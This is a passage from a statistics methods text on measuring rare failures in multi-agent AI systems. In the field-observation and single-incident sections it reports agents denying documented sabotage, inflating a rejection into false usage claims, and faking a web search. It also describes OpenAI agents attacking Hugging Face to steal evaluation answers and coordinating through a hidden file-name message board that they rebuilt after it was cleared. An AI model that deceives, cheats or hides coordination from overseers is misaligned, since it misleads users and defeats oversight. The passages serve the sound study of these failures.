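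If *π* is the true rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the flagged share is

*p* = *Se* × *π* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *π*).

Solving for *π* gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of screening tests:

*π* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

With the numbers above, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.01, the true rate. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. If researchers believed the specificity was 94%, they would get −0.2%, and if they believed it was 96%, they would get 2.2%. An estimate of specificity from 500 messages that contain no correction has a standard error of about one percentage point, as large as the true rate.

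*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a more suitable application. It used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points, after checking the model coder on 164 hand-labelled pairs of comments. The researchers recalculated their intervals by resampling both whole papers and the coder's error rates. But they had not measured those rates on pairs of human comments, so they had to assume the rates were the same there.

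Prediction-powered inference does not need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People code a random sample, the model codes everything, and the sample shows how far the model's count is off. In the version known as PPI++, the estimate is

*h* + *λ*(*P* − *s*),

where *h* is the share of the sample that people flagged, *s* the share of the same sample that the model flagged, and *P* the share of all messages that the model flagged. The weight *λ* was always 1 in the original method, but PPI++ chooses the value that gives the smallest variance. Suppose people find corrections in 5 of 500 messages, the model flags 27 of those 500, and it flags 5.85% overall. The estimate is then 1.45% with *λ* = 1, and 1.07% with the best weight, which is about 0.15.

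The table compares approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for 500 hand-coded messages from a very large collection, assuming independent messages and the same model coder:

| Method | True rate 1% | True rate 30% |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Hand-coded sample alone | 0.44 | 2.05 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| Prediction-powered, *λ* = 1 | 0.98 | 1.14 |
| Prediction-powered, best *λ* | 0.42 | 1.09 |

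For a common category, using the model's labels nearly halves the standard error. For a category that covers 1% of messages, two of the corrections are worse than ignoring the model, and the best weight hardly improves on hand coding. A model with this specificity is more useful for finding messages for people to read, provided that they also sample messages it did not flag.

When a coder does little better than chance, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula approaches zero, and small errors in the inputs become very large errors in the estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns in conversations with transaction agents. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no formula can recover a rate from that. The paper also warns against applying a sensitivity measured on one unit, such as recurring patterns,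 to another, such as single messages. Prediction-powered inference needs a hand-coded sample drawn at random from the material being studied, and it treats the human labels as correct.

Comparisons between groups are more easily distorted than single rates. Suppose a new prompt leaves the true rate of corrections at 1% but makes agents discuss figures more, which lowers the coder's specificity from 95% to 93%. If researchers assume 95% for both conditions, the adjusted rates are 1.0% without the prompt and 3.3% with it, so the prompt seems to have tripled the number of corrections.

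*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example from biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than another, but the judge was much worse at marking the better model's answers, and its raw marks put that model 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. PPI++, with a separate hand-labelled sample for each model, correctly put the better model ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. Researchers who compare conditions should therefore hand-label a sample from each, and should not trust any correction when the judge is this poor.

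### What field observation adds

Researchers can count only the categories that the codebook's writers thought of, and observing working groups for a long time is a good way to find new ones. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed the AI Village as an outside observer. The AI Village is a project in which 27 agents from several developers work eight hours a day on open-ended goals, with a group chat, email and shared documents.

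One of the projects was a game in which some agents were secret saboteurs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in a routine update that it was one, and Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out. Sonnet denied it, even after another agent produced the timestamped logs. Other agents began to doubt the evidence, and Opus 4.5 apologised for "amplifying unverified information". The reservoir codebook above has no code for this event, because it covers adopting and correcting a wrong claim but not withdrawing a right one.

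Another incident shows why the unit of coding matters. The agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and received a polite, probably automated rejection. They recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, then exaggerated the claim as they reused it. Eventually they told people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. A coder who compared each message only with the one before it might see small exaggerations and miss the full error, which becomes visible when the claim is traced back to Heifer's original email.

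One group of agents spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them it did not exist, the agents pointed to logs of their search. A codebook should therefore distinguish a record that agents discussed something from evidence that it is true.

Kozobarich's account shows that such things happen, but not how often. Observers tend to remember striking incidents, and nobody counted the false denials that persuaded no one. To estimate a rate, researchers can define a category that covers the incident and test it in new runs. In the reservoir group, for instance, they could insert a message in which agent 3 denies ever having posted 65,000, and count how often agent 4 withdraws its correction.

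## Estimating failures that rarely happen

Coders may read every transcript in a study and find no failures. Suppose the reservoir group answers correctly in all of 300 runs. A group that fails on average once in 500 runs would have no failures in 300 runs 55% of the time, so the reservoir group's true failure rate need not be zero.

### What zero failures rule out

If a group fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The exact 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

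*U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 300 clean runs, *U* is 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *U* is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text, calculates that bringing the limit below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials. These limits are one-sided. The usual two-sided exact interval keeps half of the 5% for errors in the other direction, so its upper end after 300 clean runs is 1.2%.

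The limit covers only failures that the coders would have recognised. If they catch half of all failures, a count of 0 in 300 is compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

Recognising a new kind of failure may take several examples. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, searched about 700,000 samples from real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for previously unlisted kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed their search would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, finding nothing rules out new kinds with a rate above about 0.003%. The rule of three would have given a limit of 0.0004%, which is right only if a single example is enough to recognise a new kind.

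### How the prior changes the answer

A Bayesian analysis combines the runs with a prior, a distribution that describes which failure rates seemed plausible beforehand. The prior is usually a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which acts roughly like *a* earlier failures and *b* earlier successes. After *n* clean runs, the updated distribution is beta with parameters *a* and *b* + *n*, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). The table shows the result of 300 clean runs under four priors. In each case, the true failure rate has a 95% probability of being below the value in the last column.

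| Prior (*a*, *b*) | What it assumes | Mean | 95% limit |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1, 1 | All rates are equally likely | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | Jeffreys prior, a common default | 0.17% | 0.64% |
| 2, 98 | Similar groups failed about 2% of the time | 0.50% | 1.18% |
| 1, 999 | Failure is probably very rare | 0.08% | 0.23% |

The same data give limits that differ fivefold depending on the prior. Under the last prior, the limit was already 0.30% before the first run, so the low limit comes mostly from the prior. Even the two default priors give means that differ by a factor of two. Williams and colleagues used the Jeffreys prior for their forecasts because it adds less to the observed counts than the uniform prior does. A study that reports a Bayesian limit should also report the prior, the limit that prior implies without any data, and the exact limit for comparison.

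### Repeated runs of the same tasks

The 1% limit holds only if all 300 runs are independent. If the researchers ran 30 drought questions ten times each, any failures may be confined to a few kinds of question that the sample missed.

| Assumption about the 300 clean runs | 95% upper limit |
| :- | :- |
| All runs are independent | 1.0% |
| ICC of 0.24 within questions, beta-binomial model | 2.0% |
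| ICC of 0.24, runs divided by the design effect | 3.1% |
| The group always fails on a question or never does | 9.5% |

The beta-binomial model gives each question its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends it over dividing by the design effect, which is only a rough correction when no failures are observed. Neither method can estimate the ICC from the data, because 300 identical results don't show how failures cluster. Researchers have to take the ICC from a study with more failures, but the rarest failures may cluster more tightly than common ones.

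*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an automatic evaluator for false alarms, and the upper limit on the false-alarm rate depended heavily on the unit counted. The evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components, which gave an upper limit of 13.9%. Counting components separately under different test conditions gave 54 units and a limit of 5.4%, but the paper treats that figure as descriptive and bases its conclusion on the 20 components.

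### Deciding when to stop

The exact limit also assumes that the researchers fixed the number of runs in advance. Suppose the group fails in 1% of runs. After each failure, the researchers adjust a prompt and restart the count, stopping once they get 300 clean runs in a row. If the adjustments do nothing, each attempt has a 4.9% chance of reaching 300, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets there is 40%.

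In statistical model checking, a method from computer science, software repeats a simulation until the confidence interval is as narrow as the user requested. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents of two types move around a grid until enough of their neighbours are of their own type. One agent used a language model to classify its neighbours, while the others followed a fixed rule. The software estimated the share of satisfied agents at each of 60 steps and stopped after 20 simulations, when the 95% intervals were at most 0.1 wide. The language model made no detectable difference to the result, but it raised the computing time for the 20 simulations from 2 seconds to 8,917 seconds.

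That stopping rule works for estimating an average but not the rate of a rare failure. If a group fails in 0.1% of runs, there is a 98% chance that 20 runs will contain no failures, and researchers following the rule would then stop with an estimate of 0%. They can instead continue until they have seen a fixed number of failures, *k*. If this takes *N* runs, (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. With ten failures, its relative standard error (the standard error divided by the rate) is about 35%. At a rate of 0.1%, seeing ten failures takes 10,000 runs on average, which would take 52 days at the speed of Blando and colleagues' simulations with the language model.

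### Looking where failures are likely

Researchers can learn more per run by over-sampling risky tasks and then reweighting the results, as Williams and colleagues suggest for failures too rare for their own method. Suppose 5% of drought questions are close cases, and the group fails on 2% of these and 0.01% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.01%, or about 0.11%. A random sample of 2,000 questions would contain about 100 close cases and about two failures. If researchers instead run 1,000 questions of each kind and weight the two failure rates by 0.05 and 0.95, the relative standard error of the overall estimate falls from 68% to 34%.

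Evaluators can't neglect the easy questions. Testing a thousand of them will probably produce no failures, but a failure rate of up to 0.3% would still be plausible. Because easy questions make up 95% of the total, they could then contribute up to 0.28 percentage points to the overall failure rate, more than twice its true value.

The same reasoning applies to reading transcripts. Suppose an automatic monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 runs, and people confirm 200 failures among them. They also read 500 of the 99,000 unflagged runs and find no failures. The unflagged runs could still contain up to about 590 failures, nearly three times as many as the monitor found. Reading 5,000 unflagged runs without finding a failure would lower that limit to about 59, but reading more flagged runs would not lower it.

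### Reweighting runs from an altered model

In importance sampling, researchers sample from an altered model that fails more often than the original. They give each failed output *x* the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p* is its probability under the original model and *q* its probability under the altered one, and give every other output a weight of zero. If the original model would write a certain wrong answer 0.01% of the time and the altered model writes it 20% of the time, each occurrence counts as 0.0005 of a failure. The average weight over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate.

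In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made such models by adding a vector to the internal activations of five small open models to push them towards harmful answers. On 313 harmful requests, the weighted estimates generally matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate rates near 0.01% from 500 samples.

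This method works poorly for long runs because the weight is a product with one factor for every token. Suppose the original model repeatedly chooses between two options with probability 0.5 each, and the altered model chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. After ten choices, 1,000 altered runs have an effective sample size of about 665. After a hundred choices, it is about 17, because a few runs have nearly all the weight.

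Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model to produce the failure while penalising it for departing too far from the original. They tested this on more than 300 events, such as the appearance of a particular token, with known probabilities as low as one in a billion. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates from GPT-2 for events rarer than one in ten million fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. But the texts were at most 50 tokens long, and a run by a group of agents may contain many thousands of tokens.

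Yang and colleagues also warn that weights can look stable when the altered model has missed a whole route to failure. The estimate is then too low, and researchers can't tell from the sample. For the reservoir group, researchers could keep the weights manageable by using the altered model only for agent 2's review message. The product then covers only that message's tokens. They would still need token probabilities, which providers of closed models may not offer.

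### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Multilevel splitting leaves the model unchanged and saves runs that have already come partway to failure. It turns the stage-by-stage accounting used for planted errors into a way of sampling. Suppose the wrong figure in the reservoir example has to pass three stages:

1. Researchers run the group 1,000 times. In about 100 runs (0.1), another agent adopts the figure, and they save each run at that point.
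2. They continue 1,000 times from saved runs chosen at random. In about 50 continuations (0.05), the figure passes agent 2's review, and they save those runs too.
3. They continue 1,000 times from the second set of saved runs. About 200 (0.2) end with the wrong answer.

The estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001. If all the trials are independent, the squared relative standard errors of the stages approximately add up. The term for a stage with probability *p* and *n* trials is (1 − *p*)/(*np*), so the total is 0.009 + 0.019 + 0.004 = 0.032. Its square root is a relative standard error of about 18%. By comparison, 3,000 direct runs would give an expected three failures and a relative standard error of 58%. Reaching 18% directly would take about 31,000 runs.

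*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes this version, with fixed stages and saved simulator states, and notes that the estimate is unbiased under ideal independent sampling. In practice, the 1,000 second-stage trials share about 100 starting points. If agent 3 argued unusually well in one saved run, all ten continuations of that run are more likely to fail. With a correlation of 0.2 between continuations of the same run, the design effect raises the relative standard error from 18% to about 29%. The error would be higher still if many third-stage runs descended from the same few first-stage runs. In the extreme case, the outcome of each saved run is already settled, so the continuations add no information and the study is only as precise as its first 1,000 runs. Its relative standard error is then 100%, which is worse than that of 3,000 direct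 runs.

The estimate can be biased as well as noisy. If researchers continue only the most striking saved runs, or write an approved wrong figure into the transcript by hand, the later stages start from situations that differ from those the group reaches by itself. The estimate also leaves out any failure that skips a stage.

Adaptive versions of splitting set the stages during the study by keeping the highest-scoring 10% of samples each time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains that the algorithm copies the survivors and then has to vary the copies so they are not duplicates. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) did this with prompts made from random strings of tokens, keeping those that drew the longest answers. After 3,700 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6, they estimated that 0.034%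 of such prompts lead to an answer of 20,000 tokens or more. The same number of direct samples would probably have contained only one or two answers that long.

Eshra and colleagues compared splitting with direct sampling in four set-ups. In each, the average of five splitting estimates fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they checked this way. Their figures do not describe ordinary use, since people rarely send random strings.

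Setting a threshold from the same sample that estimates its probability also introduces a small bias. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *SCARCE* that if the estimates for single stages are not too high on average, the running estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20 times the true probability. This guarantee holds even if researchers stop early, but it does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability.

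### Forecasting from the riskiest cases

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before users send it millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures at the larger scale from each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The riskiest query in a large set is usually riskier than the riskiest in a small one. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds, Jones and colleagues found that −ln(−ln *Q*(*n*)) rises roughly in a straight line with ln *n* when *n* is large. They fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

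Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies that it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.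 A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

Angell and colleagues later ran an easier test, with encouraging results. They took 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests, estimated the elicitation probabilities for a random 30%, and accurately predicted the chance of a very risky query among the rest. Paraphrases of the same request could appear in both groups, so the test does not show that forecasts hold for new kinds of request.

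Both studies examined single models answering single queries, so such forecasts have not been tested on groups. Measuring the inputs would be much harder for groups. Jones and colleagues calculated most elicitation probabilities from the model's own token probabilities, but a group's chance of failing on a task has to be estimated from repeated runs. If a group fails on a task 0.1% of the time, there is an 82% chance of seeing no failures in 200 runs.

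The assumption of a straight line may also be wrong. If errors take hold only above a threshold, as in the spread model for planted errors, a line fitted to tasks below that threshold would underestimate the risk above it.

Forecasts also depend on how closely a test resembles real use. Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4's deployment by having it respond to real conversations with earlier models. Their forecast was 21 times too low for one misbehaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Tests of groups that use many tools and shared files have more such differences.

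Forecasts of total risk usually treat failures as independent. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents in a shared environment may fail together, for instance when they all read the same misleading page. Suppose 10,000 groups each have a 0.01% chance of failing, so that the expected number of failures is one whether or not they are independent. If the groups fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If a single shared trigger causes every failure, that chance drops to 0.01%, but all 10,000 groups fail when it occurs.

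### What a single incident can establish

Some failures are known from a single well-documented case. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how a swarm of the company's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Anderson recounts that the agents used file names in an internal package manager as a hidden message board. One agent reasoned that it should continue the attack because the other agents were doing so.

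The case shows that agents can coordinate through channels nobody designed for them, and it identifies one that engineers can block or monitor. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing it, and the agents eventually set it up again, so its first appearance was not a one-off accident.

It is weaker evidence that the board made the agents behave worse. Anderson points out that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Researchers would have to replay saved runs with and without the board to separate the two explanations.

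The case cannot show how often such attacks happen, because nobody has published a count of comparable runs without one. OpenAI had also disabled its monitoring for these evaluations and used models that refused fewer cybersecurity requests. Even if the number of runs were known, the estimated rate would be very uncertain. One failure in 1,000 independent runs gives an exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of 0.0025% to 0.56%, with the upper limit about 220 times the lower.

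Kaur's calculations show that one failure can be strong evidence that a model is able to fail but weak evidence of how often it does. If a test wrongly reports a failure 1% of the time, a confirmed failure is 100 times as likely from a model that can produce it as from one that cannot. But exactly one harmful answer to 520 prompts is only 1.5 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%. The same result is nearly seven times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to give about five harmful answers.

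Researchers can estimate how often a rare incident happens by dividing the events that led to it into stages. For the Hugging Face attack, the stages might be an agent looking for a way to cheat, finding the board, and using an exploit that another agent had posted there. Each stage is likely to be more common than the whole attack, so researchers could measure its rate in a sandbox with far fewer runs.

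## Effect sizes, multiple tests and preregistration

A study that compares groups of agents has to express the difference between them as a number, and the choice of number affects how large the difference sounds. In Vaid's networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Researchers can compare these rates in three common ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
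| :- | :- | :- |
| Risk difference | 44% − 2% | 42 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | 44% / 2% | 22 |
| Odds ratio | (0.44 / 0.56) / (0.02 / 0.98) | 38.5 |

### Why an odds ratio sounds larger

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. As cheating becomes more common, the numerator rises and the denominator falls, so the odds grow faster than the risk. Here the odds ratio is 1.75 times the risk ratio, because 98% of one set of agents stayed honest and only 56% of the other did. A reader who mistakes 38.5 for a risk ratio and multiplies it by the 2% cheating rate would expect 77% of the exposed agents to cheat. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, warns in its handbook that this mistake is quite common in published studies. It does little harm when events are rare, because the two ratios are then nearly equal.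 With rates of 0.44% and 0.02%, the risk ratio is 22 and the odds ratio is 22.1.

Odds ratios remain popular because logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces them. They also work at any baseline rate. If agents already cheat half the time, an odds ratio of 38.5 would raise their rate to 97%, while a risk ratio of 22 would put it above 100%, which is impossible. Researchers who use logistic regression should convert the results into rates for readers.

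The risk ratio depends on which outcome researchers count. The exposed agents were 22 times as likely to cheat but 0.57 times as likely to stay honest, which sounds like a much smaller effect. Switching the outcome only reverses the sign of the risk difference and inverts the odds ratio. Cochrane advises choosing the outcome before the analysis and, as a rule of thumb, counting the less common one.

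### Ratios with a baseline near zero

Suppose the reservoir group gives the wrong answer in 6 of 200 runs and a single agent does so in 1 of 200. The risk ratio is 6. One more failure by the single agent would halve the ratio to 3, and one fewer would make it undefined, because it would require dividing by zero. In either case, the risk difference would stay between 2 and 3 percentage points.

When a cell in the table of failures and successes is zero, the usual remedy is to add ½ to every cell. With 6 failures against 0, this gives a ratio of 6.5 / 0.5 = 13, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 229. Adding ¼ instead would give a ratio of 25, so the estimate depends heavily on an arbitrary constant.

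Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, prefer the Koopman score interval, which contains every ratio that a standard significance test would not reject. For 6 failures by the group and 0 by the single agent, it runs from about 1.6 to infinity. This fits the evidence, since the group probably fails more often, but the data put no upper limit on how much more. If neither fails, the data contain no information about the ratio, so researchers should report the upper limit for each failure rate instead.

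Whether an interval includes 1, the value for no difference, can also depend on the method. Fagerland and colleagues use a medical trial in which 7 of 34 children survived on one dose of a drug and 1 of 34 on another. Six methods gave lower limits from 0.91 to 1.22 and upper limits from 27 to 181.

### An interval for the error amplification factor

An error amplification factor is a risk ratio, so the same methods apply. Suppose a group gets 30 of 50 tasks wrong (60%) and a single agent gets 25 of another 50 wrong (50%). The factor is 1.2. Ratios have a skewed distribution, so the simplest interval uses the natural logarithm of the factor, which is 0.182. Its standard error is

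√(1/30 + 1/25 − 1/50 − 1/50) = 0.183.

Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives an interval of 0.84 to 1.72. The group might make anywhere from 16% fewer errors than the single agent to 72% more.

If both attempt the same 50 tasks, the interval also depends on how often they fail on the same ones. The variance of the logarithm is then approximately the number of tasks that exactly one of them gets wrong, divided by the product of the two error counts (30 × 25). The factor is 1.2 in every row of this table:

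| Both wrong | Only the group wrong | Only the single agent wrong | 95% interval |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 15 | 15 | 10 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| 22 | 8 | 3 | 0.95 to 1.52 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 1.02 to 1.41 |

In the first row, the failures are unrelated, so pairing gives no benefit. In the last row, the group fails on every task the single agent fails on, plus five more, and the interval excludes 1. But that result depends on those five tasks, and an exact test of a 5–0 split gives p = 0.06. Bonett and Price (2006) propose alternative intervals that are still easy to compute in *Confidence Intervals for a Ratio of Binomial Proportions Based on Paired Data*. Studies should publish all the counts, because readers cannot calculate a paired interval from the two error rates alone. When each task has several runs, researchers can calculate the interval by resampling whole tasks.

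### Standardised differences in clustered data

Differences on an unfamiliar scale, such as a rating of transcript quality, are harder to interpret than differences between rates. Cohen's *d* divides the difference between two averages by a standard deviation, so a *d* of 0.5 means that the averages are half a standard deviation apart. Clustered data have more than one standard deviation, and Hedges (2007), in *Effect Sizes in Cluster-Randomized Designs*, defines three versions of *d*. They use the variation within clusters, the variation between clusters, or the total:

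*d*(total) = *d*(within) × √(1 − ICC) = *d*(between) × √ICC.

Suppose a new prompt raises agents' confidence in the right answer by 10 points, and the total standard deviation is 20 points.

| Standard deviation used | ICC 0.2 | ICC 0.9 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Within groups | 0.56 | 1.58 |
| Between groups | 1.12 | 0.53 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In one of Hedges's examples, which compares geometry courses, the same difference in test scores gives a *d* of −0.25 using the standard deviation within classes, −0.46 using the one between classes and −0.22 using the total. The between-class version is usually the largest in magnitude in schools, where ICCs are low. Agents that debate can be so alike within each group that the within-group version is the largest instead. That version is then risky, because anything that makes groupmates agree more will increase *d* even if the difference between the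 averages stays the same.

Researchers who average each group first often divide by the standard deviation of those averages. This gives a fourth value, because the averages still contain some of the variation within groups. At an ICC of 0.2, this value would be 0.83 for groups of five and 1.02 for groups of twenty, although the prompt has the same effect in both. A study should therefore say which standard deviation it used and report the ICC and the difference in original units.

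*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) shows how much these choices can matter. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, working alone with simulated tools such as email and a calendar. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeated runs scored 0.87 for similarity in the tools the agent used and 0.69 for similarity in the details it gave them, such as search terms. Yagubyan reports a *d* of 0.75 for this gap without saying which standard deviation it uses. Dividing the gap of 0.18 by 0.75 gives a standard deviation of about 0.24.

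Yagubyan acknowledges that a mixed-effects model, which treats tasks as clusters, "would be more appropriate", but calls the simpler analysis conservative. That is reasonable for comparing models, because they all attempted the same tasks and differences between tasks only add noise. It is not reasonable for comparing the 4 ambiguous tasks with the 15 clear ones, because the analysis counts each task once per model. Details were less consistent on the ambiguous tasks (*d* = 0.74, *t* = 3.34), but if a task's scores from six models correlate at an assumed 0.5, the design effect is 3.5 and *t* falls to about 1.8, which is not significant.

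The study also concludes that clear instructions affect consistency more than the choice of model does, because the effect of ambiguity (0.74) is larger than the effect of model choice (0.08). But the two numbers are on different scales, since 0.08 is the share of variance explained by differences between models. On that scale, the effect of ambiguity is between 0.08 and 0.09, about the same as the effect of model choice.

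### Many metrics, codes and architectures

Suppose a new prompt has no effect, and researchers compare it with the old one on five measures in each of four architectures. If the 20 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold is 64%. Testing all 14 MAST categories in each architecture as well would raise this to 98%. The chance is lower when the measures overlap, but it's still far above 5%. If the researchers then reported only the significant result, they would be presenting a false positive as a real effect.

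The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection but finds more real effects. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, compare the first with 0.05/*m* for *m* tests, the second with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, and stop at the first one that misses its threshold. Here is an example with five tests:

| p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant by Holm | Significant by Bonferroni (0.01) |
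| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.004 | 0.0100 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | Yes | No |
| 0.016 | 0.0167 | Yes | No |
| 0.030 | 0.0250 | No | No |
| 0.200 | 0.0500 | No | No |

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, no matter how the tests are correlated. This may be too strict for screening hundreds of transcript codes for leads. A common alternative is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the findings.

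The result of correcting for multiple tests depends on which tests count as one family. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTeam*, tested a group of agents that writes whole software projects from a description. They used three families: five main comparisons, thirteen changes to the system judged by the structure of the code, and eight judged by running software tests. In the last family, removing the agents' shared design document lowered the share of tests passed by 5.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 9.1. The interval excludes zero, but the p-value after Holm's correction is 0.055, because the researchers corrected the p-values and not the intervals. The uncorrected p-value was about 0.008, and with one fewer of the weaker comparisons in the family, the corrected p-value would have been about 0.047. Researchers should therefore define their families before they see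 any results.

### Equivalence tests for claims of no effect

"No drift was found" can mean that a group does not drift or that the study was too small to detect drift. An equivalence test can distinguish between the two. The researchers choose a margin, the largest effect they would consider too small to matter. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects above the margin and one to rule out effects below its negative. Passing both at the 5% level is equivalent to having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between those two limits.

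With a margin of 5 percentage points either way, four studies of drift might end like this:

| Estimated drift | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 4 | −5.6 to 7.6 | −6.8 to 8.8 | Inconclusive |
| 1 | 2 | −2.3 to 4.3 | −2.9 to 4.9 | Any average drift is too small to matter |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 to 3.3 | 0.4 to 3.6 | There is drift, but too little to matter |
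| 9 | 2 | 5.7 to 12.3 | 5.1 to 12.9 | There is enough drift to matter |

The first two results would both be "not significant" in a test for any drift at all, but only the second supports a claim of no meaningful drift. If the true average drift is zero and drift varies between runs with a standard deviation of 30 points, a study needs about 310 independent runs to have 80% power to support such a claim with this margin.

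Wang and colleagues found that, on 19 projects, CodeTeam's structural score was 1.27 points higher than that of a rival system with a coordinator and workers, with a 95% interval of −0.19 to 2.67. They rightly call this difference inconclusive rather than equivalent, as they had set no equivalence margin. With a margin of 1 point, the result is inconclusive, but with a margin of 3 points, the whole interval lies inside the margin and the systems count as equivalent. Researchers who set the margin after seeing the interval could therefore choose which conclusion to report.

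The paper also compares CodeTeam with an older system, CodeS. CodeTeam scored 3.84 points higher while using about four times as much computing. When the researchers gave CodeS a similar amount, the gap shrank to 1.49 points. They give no interval for the smaller gap, so readers cannot tell whether it is also inconclusive.

### Preregistration

A preregistration is a dated document in which researchers commit to their outcomes, predictions and analysis before they collect the data. For the reservoir group, the main outcome might be the share of runs in which 65,000 determines the answer, and the prediction might be that a new prompt will lower this share by at least 5 percentage points. The document would also fix the questions, the number of runs, the model version, the codebook, the treatment of crashed runs, the families of tests and any equivalence margin. A prediction of a specific size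 is more useful than "the prompt will affect errors", because more results could prove it wrong.

Preregistration is easy to abuse when runs are quick and cheap. A team can run its whole study overnight, register the design the next day if the results look good, and then run the study again. Publishing a log of every run, including pilots, makes this harder to hide. Preregistration also can't fix a weak design. Vaid's finding that cheating spreads through networks was preregistered, but it is based on only one programming problem.

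Some researchers object that preregistration works poorly for studying emergent behaviour, because nobody can register a prediction about something they have not imagined. No team would have predicted in its plan that OpenAI's agents would use file names as a message board, or that an agent in the AI Village would apologise for a correct accusation. A team that looked only at registered outcomes could have missed both.

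The usual approach is to separate exploratory runs from confirmatory ones. In the exploratory runs, researchers can read anything, try any measure and revise the codebook as often as they like. They then register one or two specific claims and test them in new runs. The new runs are necessary because the most striking pattern in exploratory runs is usually partly luck. Suppose researchers track 30 unrelated behaviours, each of which occurs in 5% of runs. In 40 exploratory runs, the most frequent behaviour will appear about 13% of the time on average. In new runs, it will fall back to about 5%.

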